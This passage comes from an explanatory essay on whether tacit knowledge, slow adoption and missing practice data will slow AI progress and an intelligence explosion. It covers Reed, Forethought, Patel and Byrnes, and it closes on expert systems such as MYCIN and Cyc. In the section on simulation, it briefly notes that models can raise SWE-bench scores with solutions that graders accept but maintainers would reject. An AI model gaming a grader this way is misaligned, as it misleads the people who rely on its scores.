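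The same history can support the opposite forecast. If modest changes to an ape's brain were enough to start cultural accumulation, a modest change to how AI systems learn might start something similar on a much shorter timescale. Hanson's account is evidence against a single brilliant design that does everything by itself, but it gives no reason to think that machines would accumulate culture as slowly as people did.

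### From a method to its everyday use

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may transform the economy, but expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. They distinguish inventing a method from making products with it, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations learn to use the products and reorganise around them.

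New methods can arrive quickly, because researchers mostly need computers and ideas. Products take longer because they have to work reliably outside the laboratory, and developers discover many failures only through use. A developer of self-driving cars has to gather experience on real roads and expand carefully, since mistakes can kill people. Kapoor and Narayanan add that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so they expect developers to repeat this trial and correction in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. If they are right, the kind of tacit knowledge that Polanyi's bulb machine illustrates will slow AI progress.

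Adoption is even slower. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for factory productivity. Owners had replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the building unchanged. Productivity rose when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms had to experiment to find the right layout because they could not have worked it out from the motor alone.

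In medicine and other risky fields, caution adds a further delay, and for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but badly in independent ones. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

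As in the weak-link model, speeding up only the first of these stages may not help much. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated the main obstacles as the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation.

They make an important exception for misuse. An attacker doesn't have to persuade a hospital board or retrain a workforce before causing harm. This suggests that the slowness comes from particular kinds of organisation, so some legitimate users could avoid part of it too. A new company has no old factory to rearrange or long-standing habits to undo, so it can build its work around AI from the start, though it would still need a licence to practise medicine and the trust of its customers.

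The electrical comparison also assumes that people do the work of adaptation. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could propose the new factory layout, write the software that connects it to the old systems and train the staff. This would shorten the second and third stages as well as the first, though the legal and physical parts of the work would remain.

### Does needing culture mean waiting for institutions?

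Humans needed culture, but the claim that AI must wait for institutions assumes that AI would depend on culture in the same way. Yudkowsky observed that each new human has to start from nothing, because people can't copy and paste what others know. By the time a language model is put to use, it has been pretrained on far more writing than anyone could read. Anthropologists have written about how to prepare nardoo, so a model could plausibly have warned Burke and Wills about it. Depending on what past generations wrote down doesn't slow AI progress, because the writing already exists.

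Other things that institutions hold are harder to obtain:

| What the institution holds | Example | How an AI could get it | What might cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Accounting standards | Pretraining | Very little after publication |
| Unwritten skill | Blowing a flawless bulb | Practice, or recordings of skilled workers | Access to the work and reliable feedback |
| Current circumstances | A client has begun paying late | The firm's files and messages | Permission, or missing records |
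| Authority | Signing an audit | A change in the law, or a person who takes responsibility | Regulators, courts and insurers |

The case for waiting is strongest in the last row, because intelligence cannot make an unauthorised signature valid. But authority limits where people may use AI and has little effect on how capable it can become. Unwritten skill matters most for capability, and the dispute there is about how much experience a good learner needs.

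Yudkowsky illustrated this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Someone who knows this has domain knowledge, and predicts correctly from the first toss. A learner who knows nothing can use Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This gives 50 per cent before any tosses, 67 per cent after ten tosses with seven heads, and 72.5 per cent after a hundred tosses with 73 heads. By then the expert has almost no advantage left. The learner could also have adapted to a coin that landed heads 7 per cent of the time, which someone who could only predict 73 per cent could not. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky objects that Chollet moves from "some experience is required" to "so much experience is required that it slows everything down", and nobody has established the second claim.

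Yudkowsky added that the expert's knowledge in the coin example is worth a lot if the first few tosses matter greatly to the learner's survival. The explorers were in that situation because they had only a few weeks and three people to test recipes on, and the result of each trial was hard to interpret. A learner with a thousand harmless trials would have found the right recipe eventually. The value of institutional knowledge therefore depends on how much harm mistakes do and how soon they become apparent.

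His main real example was the board game Go. Humans built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and the program AlphaGo began with a large store of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero played against itself for three days, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its progress therefore didn't depend on the pace of the human institution or on its records.

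Go, however, is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact, the program can simulate a whole game with very little computation, and the final position determines the winner. Hanson remarked in the AI Impacts interview that people with long experience of AI could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go tractable. Few of them hold for a law firm's month-end close or for cooking manioc. Yudkowsky asked why a future system couldn't teach itself to reason or do science as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. He argued that human civilisation must have taught itself by a kind of self-play, since we had no aliens to learn from. This is a fair point about what is possible, but civilisation needed thousands of years, and faster thinking would not shorten the part of that time spent waiting for crops to grow and for poisons to take effect.

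Yudkowsky himself allowed for such delays. He imagined AI researchers running a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. The guess is not based on data, but it shows that someone can accept real bottlenecks and still expect very rapid change.

Some of Chollet's other evidence is weaker than it looks. He cited feral children, who never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky compared this to the visual cortex, which doesn't develop properly in an animal that grows up in darkness. Our ancestors reliably had light and parents, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. We can therefore infer little from feral children about what an engineer could build. Chollet also cited the modest achievements of people with high IQs, but human brains are all about the same size and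 run at about the same speed, so these people are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. Similarly, nobody could have inferred what humans would do from the fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

Yudkowsky uses the example of Garry Kasparov, who, when he was the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with advice from strong players. This is decent evidence that crowds combine their thinking badly. But Kasparov had learned from trainers, books and generations of recorded games, so his win doesn't show what a mind could do without a culture.

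### What copies can share

Henrich's own theory gives one of the better reasons to expect AI systems to accumulate knowledge quickly. He imagines two populations trying to acquire a useful invention. Each Genius has a one in ten chance of inventing it in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a one in a thousand chance, but ten friends. In both groups, someone who tries to learn the invention from a friend who has it succeeds half the time.

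Let x be the share of people who end up with it in the long run. For the Geniuses,

x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5x

which gives about 18 per cent. For the Butterflies,

x = 0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.5x)¹⁰]

which gives 99.9 per cent. The Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing, but nearly all of them have the invention because they have more people to copy. Henrich uses the example to argue that sociability did more for human technology than individual brilliance.

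AI systems might be both inventive and good at spreading inventions, because a developer who trains one copy of a model to do something can give the same skill to every other copy. If the Geniuses' attempts to learn succeeded nine times in ten instead of half the time, the share of them with the invention would rise from 18 to 53 per cent, even with one friend each. If copying never failed, all of them would eventually have it.

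Combining what different copies have learned is harder. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that two copies of a program might store the same idea in incompatible forms if they learned it separately. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a way around this, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Copies would do many different jobs, and the developer would periodically train one central model on everything they had learned, so the copies would never have to read each other's internal representations.

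Patel thinks this ability to merge experience will be one of AI's great advantages over people, but he expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a lot on the job, and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. He is probably right about skills that all consultants use. His account fits Hayek's kind of knowledge less well, because what one copy learns about a client's late payments doesn't help a copy working for someone else. Much of this knowledge would also be confidential. A law firm, for example, would not want rivals to learn from its model how it prices its work.

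### The skilled immigrant

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks the picture of slow stages rests on a poor comparison. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he describes three attitudes to using AI in a new area such as industrial design. Economists expect humans to do a lot of research and development to adapt the AI to the task. People who expect language models to become generally intelligent think AI systems will do this work instead. Byrnes thinks eventually nobody will need to do it. He argues that there are eight billion copies of roughly one human brain design, and a copy that wants to do industrial design can work out how.

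In a passage that Patel quotes, Byrnes argues that the history of electric motors is the wrong guide to how fast artificial general intelligence (AGI) would spread. He compares AGI to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who join an economy immediately, without anyone spending decades redesigning the country around them. They look for openings, learn what they don't know and ask for help, and he argues that an AGI could do the same.

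In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He wrote that it didn't yet exist, and he expects it to require a different kind of learning algorithm from today's language models. So his comparison with immigrants is about a future system, and it doesn't show how quickly firms should be able to use present ones.

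In the comments on that post, a reader objected that growing organisations lose efficiency to meetings and layers of management, and that shortages of chips and electricity could slow even a very capable AI. Byrnes answered that if one firm became bloated, others would undercut it, so a market could keep growing through many firms of a sensible size. He also expected AGI to coordinate much better than people do, and thought AI would design around scarce parts. The reader accepted that such problems have solutions but pointed out that redesigning a production chain takes many steps that have to happen in sequence.

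Real immigrants take longer to fit in than Byrnes's question implies. *On Immigration and Native Entrepreneurship* (Duleep, Jaeger and McHenry, 2021) starts from the fact that some immigrants have skills that don't immediately transfer to the new country. A foreign doctor, for example, may spend years requalifying. But the paper's theory also supports part of Byrnes's case, because immigrants who can earn less from their old skills give up less by learning new ones, and so adapt more flexibly. Byrnes was also describing the most capable immigrants, who usually find useful work long before a country could rebuild its factories.

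Immigrants have an advantage that he doesn't mention, which is that they arrive in institutions designed for humans. An employer knows how to check their references, sign a contract with them and hold them responsible for a mistake. AI has compensating advantages. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that a model could read a company's whole message history in minutes, and that hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones. A firm that had tested one copy of a model would know what it was getting with the next.

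Patel argued that people blame slow adoption too readily. Firms weren't rushing to use the models of late 2025 outside programming, so he concluded that the models must lack the necessary abilities. He called the appeal to slow diffusion a comforting excuse, or "cope". As evidence, he noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimated that AI developers' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of that.

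The revenue gap doesn't settle the matter, because either explanation would account for it. Developers would earn little if their models couldn't do the work, but also if the models could do it and firms hadn't reorganised yet. The success of AI in programming is just as ambiguous. Models are good at code, but programmers also adopt new tools readily and have automatic tests to catch mistakes. Comparing firms that use the same model would be more informative. If the model performs poorly even where managers have given it every file and permission it needs, the limit is the model's ability. If a few firms get far more out of it than their competitors do, the limit is how the competitors are organised.

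Patel's alternative is closer to the argument from institutions than it sounds. He rejects the idea that firms are too slow to change, but he agrees that what firms know is hard to get into a model. The main ability he thought the models lacked was learning the skills and context particular to a company, which is Hayek's knowledge of time and place and much of Polanyi's tacit knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers and organisations have to work through the problem sector by sector, whereas Patel thinks a better method of learning would solve most of it at once, as long as firms let the model practise where the knowledge is.

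## The argument from missing practice data

It takes time for AI to practise in the places where knowledge is held. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy centre GovAI, thinks this will determine how quickly AI becomes good at most kinds of work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, but doubts that they could then master everything else from inside a data centre.

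### Reed's premises

Reed's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Neither people nor AI systems get good at most things without practice.
2. AI developers lack the data that their models would need in order to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency can't solve this, because for most work the data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulation can't solve it either. Automated researchers can't judge success at work they don't yet understand, and in a market success depends on preferences that people haven't yet revealed.
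5. Developers will therefore get the data for most work outside programming only by putting AI to use throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI's test scores to rise without a matching rise in its ability to do real work.

Reed cites the unevenness of current models as evidence that AI needs practice. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a firm that builds RL environments. The firm says one engineer spends about a week on each environment to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, covering the whole economy would take a very long time.

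However, the week it takes to build an environment doesn't measure how many other skills improve along with the intended one. Reed admits that RL may generalise better than Mechanize's description implies, but he would have expected developers to show this by now. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, developers are betting that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks. Experiments on transfer can test that bet more directly than the time spent building each environment can.

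### Writing about a job and doing it

Programming suits language models because the text programmers write is the work itself, and GitHub, a website for storing and sharing programs, holds an enormous amount of code. Most other jobs leave behind text about the work, such as advice, commentary and descriptions. Reed compares learning from this text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion, but it isn't great at playing it.

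Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to their current level at code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most jobs are now in the position code would have been in without the internet. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help much. If a model needs 10,000 recorded negotiations, a thousandfold improvement reduces that to ten, but even those ten are unavailable if nobody has recorded any.

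This is a good argument against preparing a model fully before it starts a job. But people also start jobs without a recording of anyone doing them. A new accountant arrives with a general education, gets some instructions, and makes mistakes that colleagues correct. An AI that learned as efficiently as the accountant could do the same, so missing records limit AI only as long as it learns much less efficiently than people do.

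"No data at all" is also an exaggeration for a lot of office work, which produces contracts, court filings and ledgers, though these leave out most of the reasoning. Reed makes an exception for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work, because AI developers do this work themselves and can learn from their own use of AI.

### Why Reed distrusts simulation

If the real records are missing, developers could try to simulate the work. Reed first objects that a simulation needs a grader, and graders are unreliable even in programming. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model can therefore improve its score without writing more code that anyone would use. Reed expects the problem to be worse in fields where the automated researchers don't know what good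 work looks like.

His other objection comes from Hayek. In Hayek's examples, somebody already knows about the idle machine or the half-empty steamer, but Reed thinks some knowledge exists nowhere until people act. Nobody knows whether customers will like a new restaurant until it opens, so even a perfect simulator would lack the necessary input. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and his plans are useless about five minutes into the game.

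The restaurant example is convincing, but a lot of work doesn't depend on hidden preferences. For example, an accounting standard determines how a law firm should record its payments, regardless of how customers react. A simulation of that work can be wrong for other reasons, such as leaving out an unusual contract, but somebody who knew about the contract could add it.

Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with two reinforcement learning researchers, supports Reed's view of simulation on more general grounds. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it believes. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". They are much more hopeful than Reed about agents that learn continuously, but they have an interest in the outcome because they founded a company to build them.

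Real work is also hard to repeat. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the mathematics educator, Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. Anyone can check whether a model ordered the right package online, but a shop's bot detectors will block a thousand simultaneous attempts at the same purchase. A developer can copy a coding project into hundreds of identical containers and let the model attempt the same feature in each. Because every attempt starts from the same point, any difference in the results must come from what the model did. Nobody can replay a day of trading or the founding of a business this way.

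Reed considers whether developers might avoid this problem by running parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He counts this as another form of deployment because it would still be slow and expensive. That makes his conclusion harder to refute but less specific, because the important question becomes how many months or years such a project would take.

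In an interview for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Reed imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use such data would take even longer. Delays like these could add several years.

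### Patel's dilemma

Patel argued in December 2025 that practice tasks are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't near if they won't. The second claim relies on a comparison with people, who don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* applies this argument to robots. People can quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control and do useful work with them, so Patel concludes that the hardware is mostly good enough. Developers collect demonstrations of laundry folding in a thousand homes because they have no AI that learns as quickly as a human operator.

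One reply is that developers only need practice tasks until they have built an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. Patel answered that automating AI research does not require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills. He inferred that developers expect their models to keep generalising badly.

That inference is weak, because developers also need revenue in the meantime. Suppose a set of PowerPoint tasks costs $1 million and brings in $3 million a year. Buying it makes sense even if the developer is certain that models will be able to learn PowerPoint on the job two years from now. The purchase loses money only if models gain that ability before the tasks have earned back their cost.

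Another reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but not for the company-specific skills that most jobs require.

The dilemma also leaves out the possibility, suggested by a reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website, that a model could learn how to learn by practising in enough different environments. The tasks would then be neither pointless nor a sign that human-level AI is far away. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a collection of replies to an earlier essay by Patel, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a related objection. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles RL. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, but he considers these differences of degree, and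 both are shrinking.

The difference in degree is still very large. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments before adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many. Bigger models learn more from the same text, but simply making them bigger won't close the gap. Researchers describe a model's prediction error with a formula of the form

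error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model makes the middle term zero. The developer could then use less text and let the last term grow until the error was back where it started. With the constants that DeepMind's researchers measured in 2022, this would reduce the text by a factor of only about ten.

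Patel points out in the same essay that this may not matter much commercially. It would never be worth training a person who had to read all of GitHub to become a competent programmer, but an AI developer can afford to train a model this way because it pays for the training once and then sells the skill in billions of sessions. So even if models don't learn on the job, they could do a large share of common office work. The second half of the dilemma is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because AI that falls short of human learning could still change the economy a great deal. Patel has since changed his mind about whether such models could automate AI research.

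### Networks and learning algorithms

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed reply to arguments like Reed's. Forethought, a research group, agrees that shortages of data will slow AI progress, but it separates three kinds of shortage:

| What is missing | Meaning | Example from bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data a developer already has | A thousand more month-end closes of the same kind |
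| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | The same closes, done by a more skilled accountant |
| Coverage | Knowledge or skills that are absent from the data | The steps of a close, where the developer had only the finished books |

Reed's argument is mostly about coverage. Forethought replies that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. The AlphaZero algorithm can train a network to play chess or Go, though a network trained only on chess can't play Go. Researchers first used the transformer, the network design behind current language models, for translation and later for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among people who hunted on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory. On this view, the AI that emerges from an intelligence explosion might know nothing about a given law firm but could quickly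 learn the firm's work once deployed there.

AlphaZero and the transformer show that one algorithm can work in many domains, but not that it will learn from few examples in each. AlphaZero's games all have exact rules, and the transformer needed vast amounts of new data in each new field. The human brain is a much better precedent for learning from few examples in new domains.

Reed also drew on evolution, but for the opposite purpose. He argued that evolution had a varied set of real problems to work with, and that without such a set, researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better. Forethought proposes a test in which automated researchers develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, try it on an unfamiliar video game, specialised accounting software or a badly designed government computer system, and keep revising it until it learns all of them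 quickly. Developers could select for success in unfamiliar domains, which evolution never did.

Patel now defends a similar position. He suggests measuring how fast a model masters a game it has never seen, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. These tests are better than most because they measure learning, so a model can't pass by having practised the answer. But they don't fully answer Reed, because an algorithm might learn any video game in an hour and still struggle when feedback takes six months to arrive, as it does for a hiring decision. For this reason, Forethought expects developers to include some real tasks in the tests.

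The algorithm doesn't exist yet. Forethought lists several ways to get it, including better training methods, learning from material in the model's current input, and synthetic data based on a small amount of real data. It isn't sure that training from scratch will ever match people, but it expects some combination to work because an intelligence explosion would fit many years of research into one year.

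### Getting firms to share what they know

Even an AI that learns quickly would need data to learn from. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of the job. For skills that only one person has, the AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice. Reed's TSMC example involves similar recordings. He expects years of failed attempts because he assumes learning from such messy material will remain difficult, while Forethought assumes the intelligence explosion has already solved that problem.

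Forethought is more worried that firms will refuse to share their data. Many companies are profitable because they know something competitors don't, and AI developers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A developer could offer a company more than its expected future profits in exchange for the data, since the data would be worth more across the economy than to its owner. The developer could also train a separate model that only that company may use.

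Such deals could fail even when everyone would gain, according to a footnote in the Forethought article. Suppose Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company now controls the scarce input and takes $4. The two sellers share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they earned between them before. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and could have had $4 by refusing. The companies would have to coordinate, and they might not manage it.

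Despite this, Forethought guesses that if there is an intelligence explosion, AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of it. Once one firm in an industry has adopted AI, its rivals will find it hard to avoid adopting it too. The guess doesn't cover hospitals, governments or protected monopolies, where competitive pressure is weaker.

### Better data than people can provide

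Reed largely grants in his essay that AI can learn to do AI research, but he told Transformer that missing data would slow this too. Research requires skills such as judging which experiments are worthwhile, and much of the knowledge involved is tacit. Forethought agrees that the lack of data could cause a significant delay. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research process, though they already employ the experts they would need.

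Forethought's more original points are about what happens after "AI-human parity", when a developer would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It estimates that the AI systems and researchers together might then provide ten times as much research labour as the researchers alone. If the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, progress would be about three times as fast.

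One difficulty is the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts or their existing work. Until now, developers have improved their data by discarding bad text and paying for better demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods stop working once the AI is better than the experts. It then has to produce better work than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer, and train its successor on that work.

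Forethought doesn't think progress will stop at the ceiling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Mathematics is an encouraging example. Patel notes that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and since the problem was previously unsolved, no mathematician can have shown it the solution. But a mathematical proof is unusually easy to check, and it is harder to check whether a ten-year company strategy is better than any a human would devise.

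The other difficulty is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such examples will exist. A person might learn the new technique from one good paper, but a model with poor sample efficiency would need the AI to write many varied examples first. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invents.

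A reader of the Forethought article thought this might prevent an intelligence explosion from starting. The reader argued that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so AI may need human-level sample efficiency before it can accelerate research at all. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that AI could compensate with constant checking, testing and long thinking, and that in practice people would keep doing the parts with little data. That works at the start, but people will become less useful as the methods move away from anything they have studied.

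### Does the delay grow?

Forethought's main claim is that these difficulties will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. The human data is missing at every step beyond the ceiling, so its absence should make each step harder by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, two stages that would have taken four months and one month instead take six months and one and a half months.

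A longer example shows how much depends on "the same proportion". Suppose that with no shortage of data, four equal improvements in AI would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The table shows how these times change under different assumptions about the delay.

| Delay from missing data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
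| Each step takes 6 months longer | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 46.5 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

With a constant 50 per cent penalty, each step still takes half as long as the one before. If the penalty doubles each time, it exactly cancels the speed-up and progress never accelerates. In general, if a step would take T months and the penalty multiplies this by p, the next step is shorter only when

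(T_next × p_next) / (T × p) < 1

As Forethought points out, a constant p cancels out. When the underlying times halve, progress accelerates as long as the penalty grows less than twofold per step. If the underlying times shrank by only 10 per cent, a penalty that grew by 12 per cent per step would stop the acceleration. The new argument assumes the conclusion of an earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

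The right row depends on whether AI gets faster at producing training data at the same rate as at the rest of research. In the 50 per cent row, the extra work on data takes 6 months, then 3, 1.5 and 0.75. In the last row it takes 6 months, then 12, 15 and 16.5. The last row therefore requires data to take longer to produce even as the AI producing it improves. That could happen if every improvement made good work much harder to check, but that's a lot to assume.

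Reed's argument fits the third row better. If AI has to wait six months for real customers, patients or factories at every step, faster thinking won't shorten the wait. Progress would accelerate at first, but no step would ever take less than six months. Ten steps would take about 84 months, compared with 36 under the constant 50 per cent penalty. AI would still improve very quickly by historical standards, but without the runaway part of the explosion.

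Forethought's reason for expecting a constant penalty doesn't rule this out. The same human data is missing at each step, but substitutes for it could become easier or harder to produce. Just above the ceiling, experts can still write and check tasks that they couldn't solve. Further above it, they may not be able to check them either. But a model that is better at software is also better at building software tasks. Forethought also describes a case where the ceiling helps. If good data has been getting harder to find for years, that growing difficulty has already slowed past progress. Beyond the ceiling the difficulty would stop growing, and progress would accelerate more than past trends suggest.

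Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. For software research, most of which is done on computers, the constant penalty is a reasonable guess. For work that needs experiments on people or machines, the fixed delay is more plausible. A separate worry is that some techniques help only when computing power keeps growing, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, now thinks this effect is small.

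### What evidence could distinguish these cases

The slowed cases all begin with an 18-month step, so finding out which one is correct would require following the delay over several steps.

The closest thing to a record of recent steps is OpenAI's published data on how well 13 of its models predict unseen code from its own projects. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The models' error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. So a shortage of good text hasn't produced a general slowdown.

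*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes the acceleration to OpenAI fixing a problem that had hampered its efforts to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI could then apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that it had not yet exploited. That would be a one-off jump. A single bend in the line can't distinguish this from AI speeding up its own development, let alone show how a data penalty would change far above human level.

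Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much past progress depended on better data by combining public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025 with model designs from each year, using small models. Newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Nobody can keep filtering the same internet text for ever, which seems to support Reed. But Patel points out that the improvements came from better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers produced without expertise in other fields. Automated researchers could test many more filters. The result may also not hold for large models, which have room for mediocre text as well as good text.

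Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about intelligence explosions rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that it needs experiments. To study practice data, developers could measure how much computing power and human time it takes to produce training material that improves a model by a fixed amount, and repeat this as the model gets better. They could compare fields where the model outperforms the best experts with fields where it doesn't. If the resources needed for new material fell as quickly as those needed for other research, Forethought's constant penalty would look right. If they fell quickly in mathematics but barely at all in medicine or management, AI research could accelerate while much of the economy still lacked practice data.

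## What the history of AI research shows

Nobody has yet run those experiments on practice data, but AI researchers have been short of expert knowledge before. In the 1970s and 1980s, many thought a program could only be as good as the knowledge people typed into it. Later systems learned from examples or from their own practice, and the best of them did far better than the earlier programs. These cases are some evidence about whether the speed of progress depends more on expert knowledge or on general methods.

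### A program for treating infections

An expert system is a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built one called MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. One of its several hundred rules was that if a bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the group Bacteroides. MYCIN worked backwards, searching first for rules that would identify the organism and then for rules that would establish their conditions. It prompted the doctor for whatever it couldn't work out.

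When two rules with strengths a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them:

combined strength = a + b × (1 − a)

Two rules with strengths 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gave 0.8. Specialists had estimated these strengths themselves.

MYCIN gave good advice. Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, while Stanford's infectious disease experts scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent. Ten cases aren't many, but nothing suggests that MYCIN was worse than the experts. Hospitals never adopted it for routine use, partly because doctors had to type in a lot of information and it was unclear who would be liable for mistakes.

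Shortliffe's colleagues later removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning program, which they called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". It worked just as well with rules for interpreting lung tests. So the method carried over immediately, but somebody still had to write the rules for the new field. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this research at Stanford, called acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck in AI. An engineer would interview a specialist for months, turn the answers into rules, run the program on some cases and go back to ask what had gone wrong. Specialists often couldn't explain their own decisions.

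The rules also went out of date. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' orders included the right parts. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and staff changed about half of them every year.

Knowledge was the bottleneck for expert systems, but only as long as people had to write the rules. A better reasoning program would have helped MYCIN very little, while more rules would have let it treat more diseases.

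### Cyc and the case for content

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand. After his earlier program Eurisko stalled, he had concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He planned to enter facts until Cyc had enough of them to read and learn on its own. An entry might link "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as", and a reasoning program could draw conclusions from long chains of such entries. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck in AI and that they changed Cyc's design only when new content required it.

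Hanson defended Cyc in 2008, in an exchange with Yudkowsky that they later published as a book. He thought that AI researchers wasted effort by starting every project from scratch, whereas Cyc offered knowledge that many programs could share. He also predicted that if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, even if they had to translate it into another form.

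Yudkowsky called almost everything in Cyc "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random strings and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought the test would show that Cyc understood little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if somebody replaced every word with a random one.

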